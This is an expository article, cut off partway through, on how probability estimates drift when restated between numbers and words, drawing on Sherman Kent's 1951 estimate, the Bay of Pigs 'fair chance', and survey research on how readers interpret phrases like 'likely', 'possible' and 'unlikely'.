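# How probability estimates change between numbers and words when they are retold

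## What does it mean for a probability to drift in retelling?

People state probabilities as numbers or in words. A weather forecaster may give a 70% chance of rain, or may just call rain likely. People who pass a forecast on often switch from one form to the other. For example, someone writing a summary puts an analyst's number into words, and a reader turns the words back into a number, which may not match the analyst's. The difference matters wherever people act on forecasts they did not make themselves. That now includes the public argument over artificial intelligence, in which most people hear researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe second- or third-hand.

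American intelligence officers ran into the problem early, and two Cold War episodes are still the standard examples. Readers took the odds to be lower than the writer intended in one episode and higher in the other.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting, what odds the phrase stood for. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He writes that this jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues,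 had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other Board members, who had worked on the text together and approved the sentence, what they had meant by it. The lowest answer was odds of about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20. This troubled Kent and his ally on the Board, Max Foster, more than the chairman's surprise had. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and they began to wonder whether the Board had spent five months agreeing only on wording.

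The estimate had no single probability even before the chairman misread it. The panel members had signed a common conclusion because they could all accept the phrase, though the probabilities they had in mind spanned sixty percentage points. The chairman's reading was too low for Kent, but possibly about right for the member who had 20% in mind.

Kent was writing about thirteen years after the conversation and describing his own part in it, so the exact figures may be slightly off. In a footnote, he complains that a 1958 book on the CIA had already printed a "somewhat garbled version" of the story.

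### The "fair chance" of 1961

The Bay of Pigs story is more famous but less well supported. In early 1961 the CIA was training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro's government. The new president, John F. Kennedy, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, to review the plan. In the usual telling, the Chiefs privately put the odds at about three to one against success but wrote that the plan had a "fair chance", which led Kennedy to think they had endorsed it. The exiles landed on April 17, and Castro's army defeated them within days.

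The phrase "fair chance" does appear in the Chiefs' paper of February 3, 1961, which the State Department has published in its series Foreign Relations of the United States as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. The Chiefs wrote that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success", and they put no number next to it. They addressed the paper to Robert McNamara, not Kennedy, but Kennedy did discuss their evaluation, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

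The number, however, comes from one man's memory. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report for the Chiefs, spoke to the historian Peter Wyden about fifteen years afterward. In *War and Chance*, a book on how foreign policy officials handle uncertainty, Friedman (2019) reports Gray telling Wyden that the Chiefs had believed the odds of success were roughly three in ten. That is 30%, or a little over two to one against. "Three to one against" would be 25%, so the anecdote has itself drifted slightly. Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. According to Wyden's book, as quoted in *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), his group had expected people to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". In a separate article, Friedman says the Chiefs had agreed on the 30% internally, but doesn't mention the interview or the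 fifteen-year gap.

Officials read the phrase in different ways. An official inquiry questioned the participants in May 1961, and the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* preserves its notes, though not verbatim testimony. McNamara told the inquiry that the chances had been "marginal" and that the Chiefs had thought so too. But Friedman quotes David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, as answering that "the plan they had should have accomplished the mission". Kennedy complained to an aide that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work".

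That complaint dates from after the defeat, when a president had good reason to remember being badly advised. Heard (2019), reviewing *War and Chance* under a pen name for the CIA's journal, raises this objection to Friedman's use of presidents' complaints generally: policymakers, like everyone, "remember their own history with advantage". The one earlier trace is from February 8, five days after the Chiefs' memorandum, when the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote to Kennedy that Defense and the CIA "now feel quite enthusiastic" about the invasion, according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation. "Defense" includes more people than the Chiefs. Still, little of any caution Gray meant by "fair" remained in what Bundy told the president that week.

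The Chiefs' phrase also described an earlier plan, not the Bay of Pigs landing that made it famous. They were judging a landing near the city of Trinidad. Kennedy found that too conspicuous, and in mid-March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. According to the same State Department notes, General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Chiefs' staff, told the inquiry that the "fair chance" had been the verdict on the earlier plan. Wheeler recalled a narrower doubt about the Bay of Pigs version. If the landing went badly, the exiles were supposed to fade into the swamps and move on to the mountains, and he felt that this escape had "less than a fair chance of success".

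A less quoted episode from the same weeks shows more clearly how a number can be lost in retelling. In late February the Chiefs sent three officers to inspect the exiles' training camp. Bates and Rosenbloom report that the officers put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and added that the landing would fail without surprise. Together, those judgments put the chance of success at no more than about 15%. In their next report to the president, the Chiefs expected the plan to achieve "initial success", with ultimate success depending on whether it set off further action by Castro's opponents.

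The Chiefs used the vague phrase "fair chance" about a plan that later changed. Officials drew different conclusions from the phrase, and one of its drafters said long afterward that it had meant about 30%. Nobody recorded how high Kennedy himself put the odds in February 1961.

### The parts of a probability statement

A retelling can alter other parts of a forecast while leaving the probability word unchanged, as the change of landing site suggests. The usual telling leaves this out.

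Kent gave an example that has every part of a complete probability statement except a condition. He wrote that if estimators call it unlikely that Castro will try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, they mean that they see around a 25% chance that he will try. The event is an attempt to shoot down a U-2, the time limit is November 1965, the believers are the estimators, and the probability is around 25%. The missing condition could be that the flights continue.

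The event being estimated can change in a retelling. The Chiefs gave a favorable assessment of "initial military success" but only a fair chance of "ultimate success". One witness before the 1961 inquiry kept the two separate. In another State Department *Memorandum for the Record*, he recalled that the Chiefs gave the force a "reasonable chance of establishing a lodgment", meaning a foothold on the coast, and said ultimate success depended on uprisings. Someone who repeats only the first half of that assessment says something that is true and sounds encouraging, but is about a much easier event.

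People easily drop the time limit when they retell a probability because it is a dull detail, but leaving it out can change what the number means. If an event has a 25% chance of happening in any given year, and the risk stays the same from year to year, its chance of happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Someone who hears "25%" with no deadline may assume it covers one year or thirty.

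Conditions do at least as much damage. The chance that the invasion succeeds is

P(success) = P(success | uprising) × P(uprising) + P(success | no uprising) × P(no uprising)

where the bar means "given". McNamara remembered the chance of uprisings as four or five in ten. Take 45%, and suppose purely for illustration that the exiles had a 60% chance if Cubans rose against Castro and no chance if they did not. The overall probability is then 27%. An official who reports the 60% and forgets the "if" has more than doubled it. Something like the reverse has happened to the Chiefs' own sentence. The State Department summary has them finding a fair chance *if* significant local support developed within the first two days. The concluding sentence of their memorandum has no such clause, although they had written just above it that ultimate success would need a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on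 forces. It matters which version a reader gets, since a fair chance given an uprising is a good deal worse than a fair chance overall.

Retelling can also change whose opinion a probability is said to be. Gray's committee was somewhat pessimistic about the plan, and the Chiefs muted its doubts in their own report. By the time Bundy described the mood at "Defense", the opinion had passed from one group to another at least twice. Kent noticed a stranger problem with the phrase "we believe it likely that", which estimators liked to use. He reckoned that "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, so a very literal reader would multiply them and get 56%, which no estimator intended. Kent ruled that "likely" expresses the odds and the introductory verb doesn't change them.

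### Subjective probability

It matters whose belief a forecast expresses because most of these probabilities are subjective. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a particular person believes something, given what that person knows. The probability of an attack in 1951 can't be checked against a long run of trials, as the odds for dice can, because the year happened only once. It still has to follow the rules of probability, so the chances of an attack and of no attack must add up to 100%, but those rules don't determine what the initial estimate should be.

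Two well-informed people can therefore hold different numbers without either having misheard the other. In April 2011, Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman recounts that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put it at 95%, the agency's deputy director at about 60%, and teams ordered to argue the skeptical side as low as 30 or 40%. Obama later said that the figures had "disguised uncertainty" and that he treated the question as "fifty-fifty". Heard relays Friedman's complaint that the advisers' estimates, taken together, implied something nearer two-thirds. Obama's probability differed from that combined estimate even though no one had used a vague word.

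### Conversion and drift

A *verbal probability expression* is a word or phrase for how probable something is, such as "likely", "unlikely", "a small chance" or "a fair chance". A *possibility word*, such as "could", "may" or "possible", conveys that something can happen without indicating how probable it is. Kent illustrated the difference with a race of ten horses, in which it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. "Serious possibility" caused trouble because it adds an adjective that suggests some odds to a word that gives none.

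A *conversion* is one step in which somebody restates a number as a word or reads a word as a number. If Gray remembered correctly, the "fair chance" estimate was converted twice, from three in ten to the phrase and then from the phrase to whatever odds each official had in mind. Official tables that fix a numeric range for each permitted word are meant to control this step. *Drift* is the difference between the probability first stated and the one a later reader takes away. If the Policy Planning Staff had read Kent's 65% as 30%, the drift would have been 35 percentage points downward. For small probabilities, the ratio can be more informative than the difference. A move from 1% to 10% is only nine points but makes the risk ten times as large.

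A probability can drift without being converted between words and numbers, as when "a fair chance" becomes "quite enthusiastic". Drift is also different from error. No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, so the chairman's lower odds look better in hindsight than Kent's, although a single outcome is weak evidence. The probability still drifted, because the chairman had misread Kent.

The figure people repeat most often in discussions of AI is *p(doom)*, an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Somebody who says "my p(doom) is 10%" has supplied a believer and a probability, but usually not the other three parts. People don't agree on what counts as the catastrophe, which may be human extinction for one speaker and a permanent loss of human control for another. They often give no deadline and don't say whether they are assuming that someone builds AI much more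 capable than people. Two researchers who both answer 10% may therefore be making different forecasts. When such a number reaches the news, as a forecast of "more than 10%" did in September 2026, a reporter who wants to state a complete forecast has to fill in the missing parts.

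## What numbers do people hear in words such as "likely" and "unlikely"?

In 1964, Sherman Kent proposed that intelligence officers use "likely" to mean about 75%. To measure how such words are understood, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to give a probability for each of 41 words and phrases. "Likely" averaged 72%, close to Kent's figure. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a study of how language models express uncertainty, combines that average with later results into a benchmark of human interpretations.

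Opposite phrases were not equally far from 50%. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, but "quite unlikely" averaged 11% rather than 21%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, also found that positive expressions such as "likely" lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except in phrases built on the word "chance". An editor can therefore change a forecast by accident. If "likely" means 72%, then "it will likely not happen" leaves a 28% chance that it will. People usually read "unlikely" as about 20%, so rewording the sentence as "it is unlikely to happen" lowers the forecast by eight points, even though the logic is the same.

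In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) tabulated the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions across 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies asked their questions in different ways. Even so, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought an official code of probability words might be workable. Their main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

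They also offered a rule of thumb for modifiers. Adding "very" roughly halves a phrase's distance from its end of the scale. Adding a negation such as "un-" moves the phrase to the other end, at about half the original distance. "Quite likely", at 79%, is 21 points from 100%, so the rule puts "quite unlikely" half that far from zero, at 10 or 11%, which is what Lichtenstein and Newman found. The rule is less accurate for plain "likely" and "unlikely". From 72% for "likely", it predicts 86% for "very likely" and 14% for "unlikely", whereas *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* gives pooled figures of 85% and 20%.

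Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, updated the averages with a meta-analysis of 21 articles from 1967 to 2018. They estimated a mean for each of 35 expressions, spaced fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and concluded that the studies share a consensus. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because for 29 of the 35 expressions the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The mean for a word may therefore combine groups who use it differently. About half the samples were students, and only one study asked patients.

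The 7% for "impossible" also shows that averages can mislead near the bottom of the scale. Mosteller and Youtz had the same word at 1%. Because nobody can answer below zero, careless or eccentric answers can only raise the mean. For words about small chances, the median (the answer of the person in the middle) is the safer guide.

### How far apart readers are

An average can stay the same for fifty years even if individual readers disagree widely. The best public data on individuals come from an online quiz run by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, who could find no earlier open dataset with many more than a hundred people. His *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports over 150,000 judgments from more than 5,000 participants. In about a third, people chose which of two phrases conveys the higher probability. For the rest, his *CAPphrase* explains, each participant gave a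 number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order.

Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated summary figures from the answers of 5,174 participants. The table shows ten of the phrases, and its last column gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which covers roughly the middle 80% of participants.

| Phrase | Median | Mean | Middle 80% of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
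| Almost no chance | 2% | 4% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 9% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 19% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 57% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 73% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 71% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 85% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 94% | 90–99% |

The mean for "likely" is within one percentage point of the 1967 figure. Readers disagreed most about "realistic possibility". Kucharski notes that the official British definition is a 40 to 50% chance, but readers' answers ranged from 25% at the 10th percentile to 80% at the 90th. Answers for "could happen" also varied widely, as one might expect of a phrase that expresses possibility.

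Thimons concludes that the vocabulary works well at the extremes and breaks down in the middle. That is right in percentage points, but readers can still differ widely on the size of a small risk. The middle 80% of readings of "highly unlikely" run from 1% to 20%, a span of only 19 points but a twentyfold difference. One fair way to compare the two ends of the scale is to use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For "likely", the odds run from 1.5 (60%) to about 5.7 (85%), a factor of nearly four. For "highly unlikely", they run from about 0.01 to 0.25, a factor of nearly twenty-five. "Almost certain" has a similar problem, since one reader hears a 10% chance of failure and another hears 1%.

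Some of the spread is noise. More than half the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five, so a difference of two or three points means little. A few people also seem to misread phrases. Kucharski mentions readers who take "highly unlikely" for "highly likely", and he drops answers very far from a phrase's mean before his analysis. Thimons kept every answer, which helps explain why the mean for "highly unlikely" is nearly double the median.

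The participants chose to take the quiz and were not representative of any country. Most were highly educated native English speakers, largely from Britain and the United States. As a rough check, the polling company YouGov asked Britons to place 16 words on a scale from 0 to 10. "Likely" averaged 6.65, somewhat below the quiz's 73%, though a score on that scale is not quite equivalent to a percentage. Background made little difference within the quiz. For the same phrase, Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as Britons did. Most of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds.

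### Disagreement between people and vagueness within one person

Experiments show that the spread for "likely" has two sources. Readers may have different exact numbers in mind, or they may have only a rough range in mind and pick a number from it because they have to give one in the quiz.

To measure how vague a word is to one person, Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability that the word could stand for (*Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, 1986). The typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and over 50 points wide for "possible", according to Wallsten and Budescu's summary in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (1995).

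A range doesn't show that some numbers inside it fit the word better than others. Most people would accept both 65% and 75% as "likely" but think one is a better example. Wallsten and his colleagues therefore used a *membership function*, written μ(p), which gives each probability p a value from 0, if the word doesn't fit it at all, to 1, if the word fits it perfectly. The function isn't a probability distribution, so its values needn't add up to 1, and a word can fit several probabilities perfectly.

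In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) measured how well a phrase describes different probabilities without mentioning numbers. Twenty graduate students looked at a wheel of chance on a screen, part red and part yellow. In one task they read a phrase such as "likely" and moved an arrow along a line to show how well it described the chance of landing on yellow. In another they saw two wheels and showed which one the phrase described better, and by how much. For "likely", the wheels had yellow areas of 50, 59, 68, 77, 86 and 95%.

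Suppose two readers do this for "likely". The values below are invented, but the two shapes are the ones Rapoport and colleagues found most often.

| Chance of yellow | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for reader A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fit for reader B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Reader A thinks 77% is the best example of "likely". At 95%, A would rather say "almost certain". Reader B thinks "likely" fits better the higher the chance goes. To turn each function into one number, take the average of the probabilities, weighted by how well the word fits each one:

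W = Σ p·μ(p) / Σ μ(p)

The average is 2.306 / 3.1, or about 74%, for A and 2.449 / 2.9, or about 84%, for B. The spread around the average, calculated like a standard deviation, is 11 points for A and 10 for B, so the gap between the two readers' averages is about as large as the spread around each. If a forecaster means 68% and writes "likely", the word fits well for A (0.8) but poorly for B (0.3).

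When the students repeated the tasks in another session, usually a day or two later, their two sets of values correlated at 0.86 on average, which suggests that the experiment measured a lasting feature of how each person understands a word. For "likely" and "probable", half the functions rose to a peak and then fell, as A's does, and most of the others rose all the way to 95%, as B's does.

Researchers haven't settled whether the meaning of a probability phrase varies more between people or within one person's own use. In a 1988 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, 20 people used 111 distinct phrases to describe 11 different chances in their own words. In about half the cases, a person's own use of a phrase varied more than its use varied between people. If a forecaster has only a rough idea of the odds, a vague word conveys that uncertainty fairly accurately. But disagreement between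 people misleads even when the writer and the reader are each quite sure what "likely" means.

### People underestimate the disagreement

Readers could avoid misunderstanding by asking for a number, but they rarely see the need. For each of 14 phrases, Brun and Teigen (1988) asked doctors to give a range of probabilities that would include 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges included less than 65% of them. The doctors knew that others might differ but underestimated how much.

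Kent's Board approved "serious possibility" without noticing how much its members disagreed about the odds. Wallsten and Budescu have called this an "illusion of communication". A word's vagueness would do much less harm if everyone noticed it, since somebody would ask what the word meant.

The quiz figures may understate how much people disagree about what these phrases mean, because the quiz showed each phrase on its own. In two studies, one with political forecasters and one with college students, readings of most phrases varied more in a specific context than without any. When a phrase describes a specific event, people can also disagree about how likely that event is.

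### What shifts a reading

The most reliable influence on the number people hear is the *base rate*, meaning how common they already think the event is. People read "probable" as a higher number when it describes snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October, because they mix in what they know about the weather.

Even professional forecasters read the same word as different numbers depending on how common the event is. When Wallsten and Budescu wrote, the US National Weather Service let its forecasters use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50%. Wallsten and colleagues tested such forecasters on medical sentences. On average, they read "chance" as 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained, which is common, and as 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects of a flu shot, which are rare. Wallsten and Budescu conclude that "meanings cannot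 be legislated", although the experiment shows only that a definition for rain didn't carry over to medicine.

In the *severity effect*, people attach a higher probability to the same word when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990) found this effect in medical scenarios. They also noted that serious illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones, so severity and base rate usually change together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

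*Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) reports three studies designed to vary severity without that confusion. The first two used scenarios about climate change, and the third used nanotechnology and nuclear materials. In all three, people read an expression as a higher probability when it referred to a severe event than to a more neutral one. Harris and Corner call this the first direct demonstration of the effect, and they blame an earlier contrary conclusion on a flawed experimental design. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a more recent literature survey, also accepts that severity raises the probability people read into an expression once researchers control for base rates.

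Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) proposed politeness as an explanation. A doctor who thinks a tumor is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the blow. A patient who expects that sort of tact will hear "possibly" and correct it upward, and will correct more when the news is worse. This makes good sense of a conversation in a clinic. It explains less about nuclear materials, where a written warning has no particular person's feelings to spare, so tact is probably not the whole story. (Severity can also affect which word a speaker picks in the first place, which is a separate question.)

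Other studies did not find that severity raises the numbers. In a 1991 study, cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of a blood transfusion's side effects whether these were illness or death. A 2021 review of 33 English-language studies of health information found that laypeople gave lower numbers for worse outcomes. They read "rare" as about 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones, and "common" as 43% and 50% respectively. The likely reason, which Weber and Hilton gave, is that readers know severe reactions are unusual. Harris and Corner's result can still be correct, but it describes the effect of severity when nothing else changes. In ordinary medical sentences the base rate changes too, and its effect may be larger.

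The severity effect is also distinct from any effect of an outcome being bad. In a study of French expressions about a child's chances in a test, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described passing than when it described failing. A study with lotteries found a similar pattern. If the severity effect arose only because bad news sounds more probable, both studies should have found the opposite.

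In two experiments that compared what forecasters meant by a phrase with how recipients understood it, the recipients' numbers were generally closer to 50%. People also treated a phrase as vaguer when somebody else had chosen it. A shift toward 50% lowers a forecast of 75% but raises a forecast of 5%, and because 5% is so small, a few points can double the apparent risk.

### Small risks and very bad outcomes

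The best experiments on small risks use drug leaflets, because regulators have had to describe those risks in words. In 1998 the European Commission proposed five terms for how often a side effect occurs. "Very common" means at least 10% of patients, "common" 1 to 10%, "uncommon" 0.1 to 1%, "rare" 0.01 to 0.1%, and "very rare" less than 0.01%. Vogel and colleagues left such words out of their meta-analysis because they describe frequency, but a patient reading a leaflet still has to turn a word into a chance.

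Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomized trials in which some participants read the official word and others read the number. Afterward, participants estimated the probability of the side effect. Those who had read words gave higher estimates for every term the meta-analysis pooled:

| Official term | Official meaning | How much higher the estimates were with words |
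|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points (95% interval 20–43) |
| Common | 1–10% | 35 points (31–40) |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11 points (6–17) |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10 points (5–16) |

The gap for "rare" is arguably the worst, though it is the smallest in percentage points, because an estimate ten points too high is at least a hundred times the official maximum for "rare". The misreading also affected whether people said they would take the drug. On a six-point scale, those who had read numbers rated themselves more likely to take it than those who had read words, by 1.45 points for very common side effects and 0.39 for rare ones.

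Participants who read the correct figure also overestimated the risk, though by less than those who read words, and between 9% and 50% of them reported the figure correctly. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some people have trouble with numbers and that others may think their own risk is above average. Two British research groups ran all the trials, mostly with people imagining that they had been prescribed the drug.

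Part of the gap in these trials comes from the Commission's definitions rather than from words in general. Few people would call something that happens to one patient in fifty "common". But other words might not have done much better, because English may have no common word that most people hear as one in a thousand. Büchter and colleagues mention a study in general practice in which patients put the two lowest-rated terms, "almost never" and "rarely", at 10% and 7.5%. In Kucharski's quiz, "almost no chance" had a median of 2%. The 2021 health review found that individuals read "rare" as anything from 0 to 80%.

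Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and someone summarizing the forecast calls it a "remote chance". The median reader in the quiz takes that phrase to mean 5%, and a reader at the 90th percentile takes it to mean 20%. The phrase alone has raised the estimate fivefold for the first reader and twentyfold for the second.

None of these experiments asked people to interpret a probability word about human extinction, so the numbers they would hear are much less certain. Harris and Corner's scenarios are the nearest match for severity, and the drug trials are the nearest for low probability. The base-rate results suggest that readers would draw on their own expectations, but nobody has experience of how often human extinction happens. A reader who finds the idea absurd might take "unlikely" as close to zero, while one who already worries about it might hear 20 or 30%.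 The severity effect would raise both estimates, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

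## What do "could" and "possible" tell a reader?

A word such as "unlikely" rules out high probabilities, but "could" rules out almost nothing. In *Epistemic Modals and Alternative Possibilities*, Turri describes the standard view among philosophers and linguists that something might happen if it happens in at least one of the possibilities that fit the available information. A forecaster can truthfully say that a flood could happen whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 95%, though at 95% this would leave out that the flood is very likely.

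Some intelligence officers wanted a word that did not imply any particular odds. In a declassified CIA letter, the writer, apparently Sherman Kent, wrote that "possible" should cover anything between certainty and impossibility "to which no numerical odds could be assigned".

Readers assign probabilities to "could" and "possible" even though neither word states one. The median reader in Kucharski's quiz put "could happen" at 40%, and *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) notes that studies typically put "possible" at 40 to 50%.

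People rely heavily on these words when they talk about danger. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and his colleagues asked people why activities such as mountain climbing and drinking are risky. In a talk on his career, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalls that people always mentioned how bad the outcome would be but mentioned its probability or frequency less than 10 to 15% of the time. Mostly they said "can", as in "you can fall and be killed".

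### Directionality

Two phrases can stand for the same number and still lead a reader to opposite conclusions, because a phrase can direct attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. Teigen called this property *directionality*. "A small chance" makes a reader think about the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think about it not happening.

Teigen demonstrated this with two imaginary forecasters. One says it is possible that the oil price will reach $20 in October, and the other says it is not quite certain that it will. Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind, perhaps 70%. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the first forecaster, who had seemed to give the event lower odds.

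People can describe the same tiny probability as "possible" or "almost impossible". Teigen described a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked students to complete the sentence "it is possible to win …". Most wrote $1,000. When he then gave them "it is almost impossible to win …", they wrote $1,000 again.

To find out whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening, researchers add "because" after it and see what reasons people give. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) did this with 481 British residents in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (24%) than "there is a small possibility" (19%). But 97% of those who read "unlikely" gave a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small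 possibility".

Directionality also affects what people decide to do. In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun described a patient who was considering a new migraine treatment. When the treatment had "some possibility" of helping, nearly everyone would have advised trying it. When it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third would have, although both phrases were supposed to mean about 30 to 35%. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended it. An editor who changes "a small chance" to "unlikely" may therefore leave the number almost intact and reverse the advice that readers take from it. (Directionality is also a proposed explanation of why probabilities rise over several retellings.)

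### What "can" means for amounts

Many forecasts are about an amount, such as how far the sea will rise, rather than whether something will happen. For amounts, speakers tend to use "can" for the top of the range. In four experiments reported in *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how much a product's performance varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it. When laptop batteries lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. The phrase they most often added to "can" was "up to".

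In a fifth experiment, people took "can" to mean that an outcome was probable, although most speakers use the word for outcomes so extreme that they are improbable. In later experiments on cosmetics and drugs, Filkukova and Teigen found that people thought the side effects a product "can" have were more frequent than its intended benefits (*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*).

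People can even mislead themselves when they call an outcome "possible". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe an earlier study in which participants looked at a range of sea-level projections and chose a rise of 45 cm as "possible". That outcome made up 10% of the projections, but the same participants later estimated its probability at 50%.

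### A challenge to the preference for extremes

Based on results like these, researchers suspected that people generally like to talk about extreme outcomes and find the middle of the range "not worth mentioning". But in most of the experiments, the sentence already contained a word such as "possible", and participants only filled in the amount. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen let people choose both the word and the amount. They gave 114 British adults the battery chart and asked them to complete the sentence "It is … that the battery will last for … hours".

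Only 15% of the usable sentences named an extreme duration. Most people picked the middle duration, which was also the most common, and called it "likely" or "expected". About a quarter of the sentences made no sense and were dropped, but the result held in three more experiments, including one with lopsided charts, so there is no general preference for extremes.

People still overestimated, however, giving their chosen duration a 64% chance on average when only about 30% of the batteries had lasted that long. They had read the chart correctly. In one experiment, people who chose only the most common interval could say almost exactly how many batteries fell within it, yet they put its probability about 38 points too high. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that after people called an outcome likely, they may have given the number that goes with that word. The researchers always asked for the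 sentence before the probability, so they couldn't test this.

The narrower claim about possibility words still holds. In a further experiment, 84% of participants judged it correct to say it is "possible" that a battery will last 3.5 hours, the maximum. The experiment didn't retest the finding about "can", because "can" doesn't fit grammatically into "It is … that". People describing a chart may also behave differently from people trying to interest an audience. When Juanchich and colleagues worded three statements with equal certainty, participants ranked the maximum as more interesting than the average.

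### When "likely" means less than 50%

"Likely" is also hard to interpret when it describes an amount. The average usually given for it, 72 to 75%, comes from studies mostly about events that either happen or don't. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,228 people, of how the word works when there are many possible outcomes.

In one study, participants saw a bar chart of the projected cost of a Norwegian road, with its peak at £100–110 million. Some judged whether each of four cost ranges was "likely" or "not likely", and others estimated the probability of each range.

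| Cost of the road | Actual probability on the chart | Participants who called it "likely" | Average estimate of its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £80 million | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| £90–120 million | 42% | 95% | 57% |
| £100–110 million | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| Over £130 million | 18% | 28% | 37% |

Official scales generally reserve "likely" for probabilities above 50 or 60%, so none of the four ranges qualifies. Yet no participant called all four "not likely". People called the narrow middle band "likely" but not the two ends, though each end was slightly more probable than that band.

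Printing the percentages on the bars hardly helped. In another study, 43 people named the narrow middle band as the "likely" cost. Its bar was marked 16%, but only ten of them gave its probability as 15 or 16%, and most gave more than 50%. With a chart of sea-level rise, people agreed more strongly that a central band was "likely" than that the range on either side was, even though the central band had a probability of 15% and each side had about 42%.

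Teigen and colleagues conclude that people call an amount likely when it is typical of the range, whatever its probability. People's prior expectations may matter too. In a small study of Norwegian students, 72% also called the high-cost end "probable", perhaps because they knew that public projects often run over budget.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that a road will cost £100–110 million, a higher chance than for any other £10 million range, and a reporter writes that the road will "likely cost about £105 million". The reporter is following ordinary usage, but a reader who knows that "likely" means about 70% will still infer a probability more than four times too high.

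### How "unlikely" affects perceived agreement

The wording of a small probability can also change how many experts seem to agree with it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, recommends "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared such negative terms with positive ones that people interpret as about the same probability.

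In one experiment, a representative sample of about 800 British adults each read one version of an IPCC forecast that global warming would reach 3°C, then estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 |
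| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |

The second row shows that swapping "unlikely" for "likely … not" is no remedy. Both sentences direct attention to the warming not happening.

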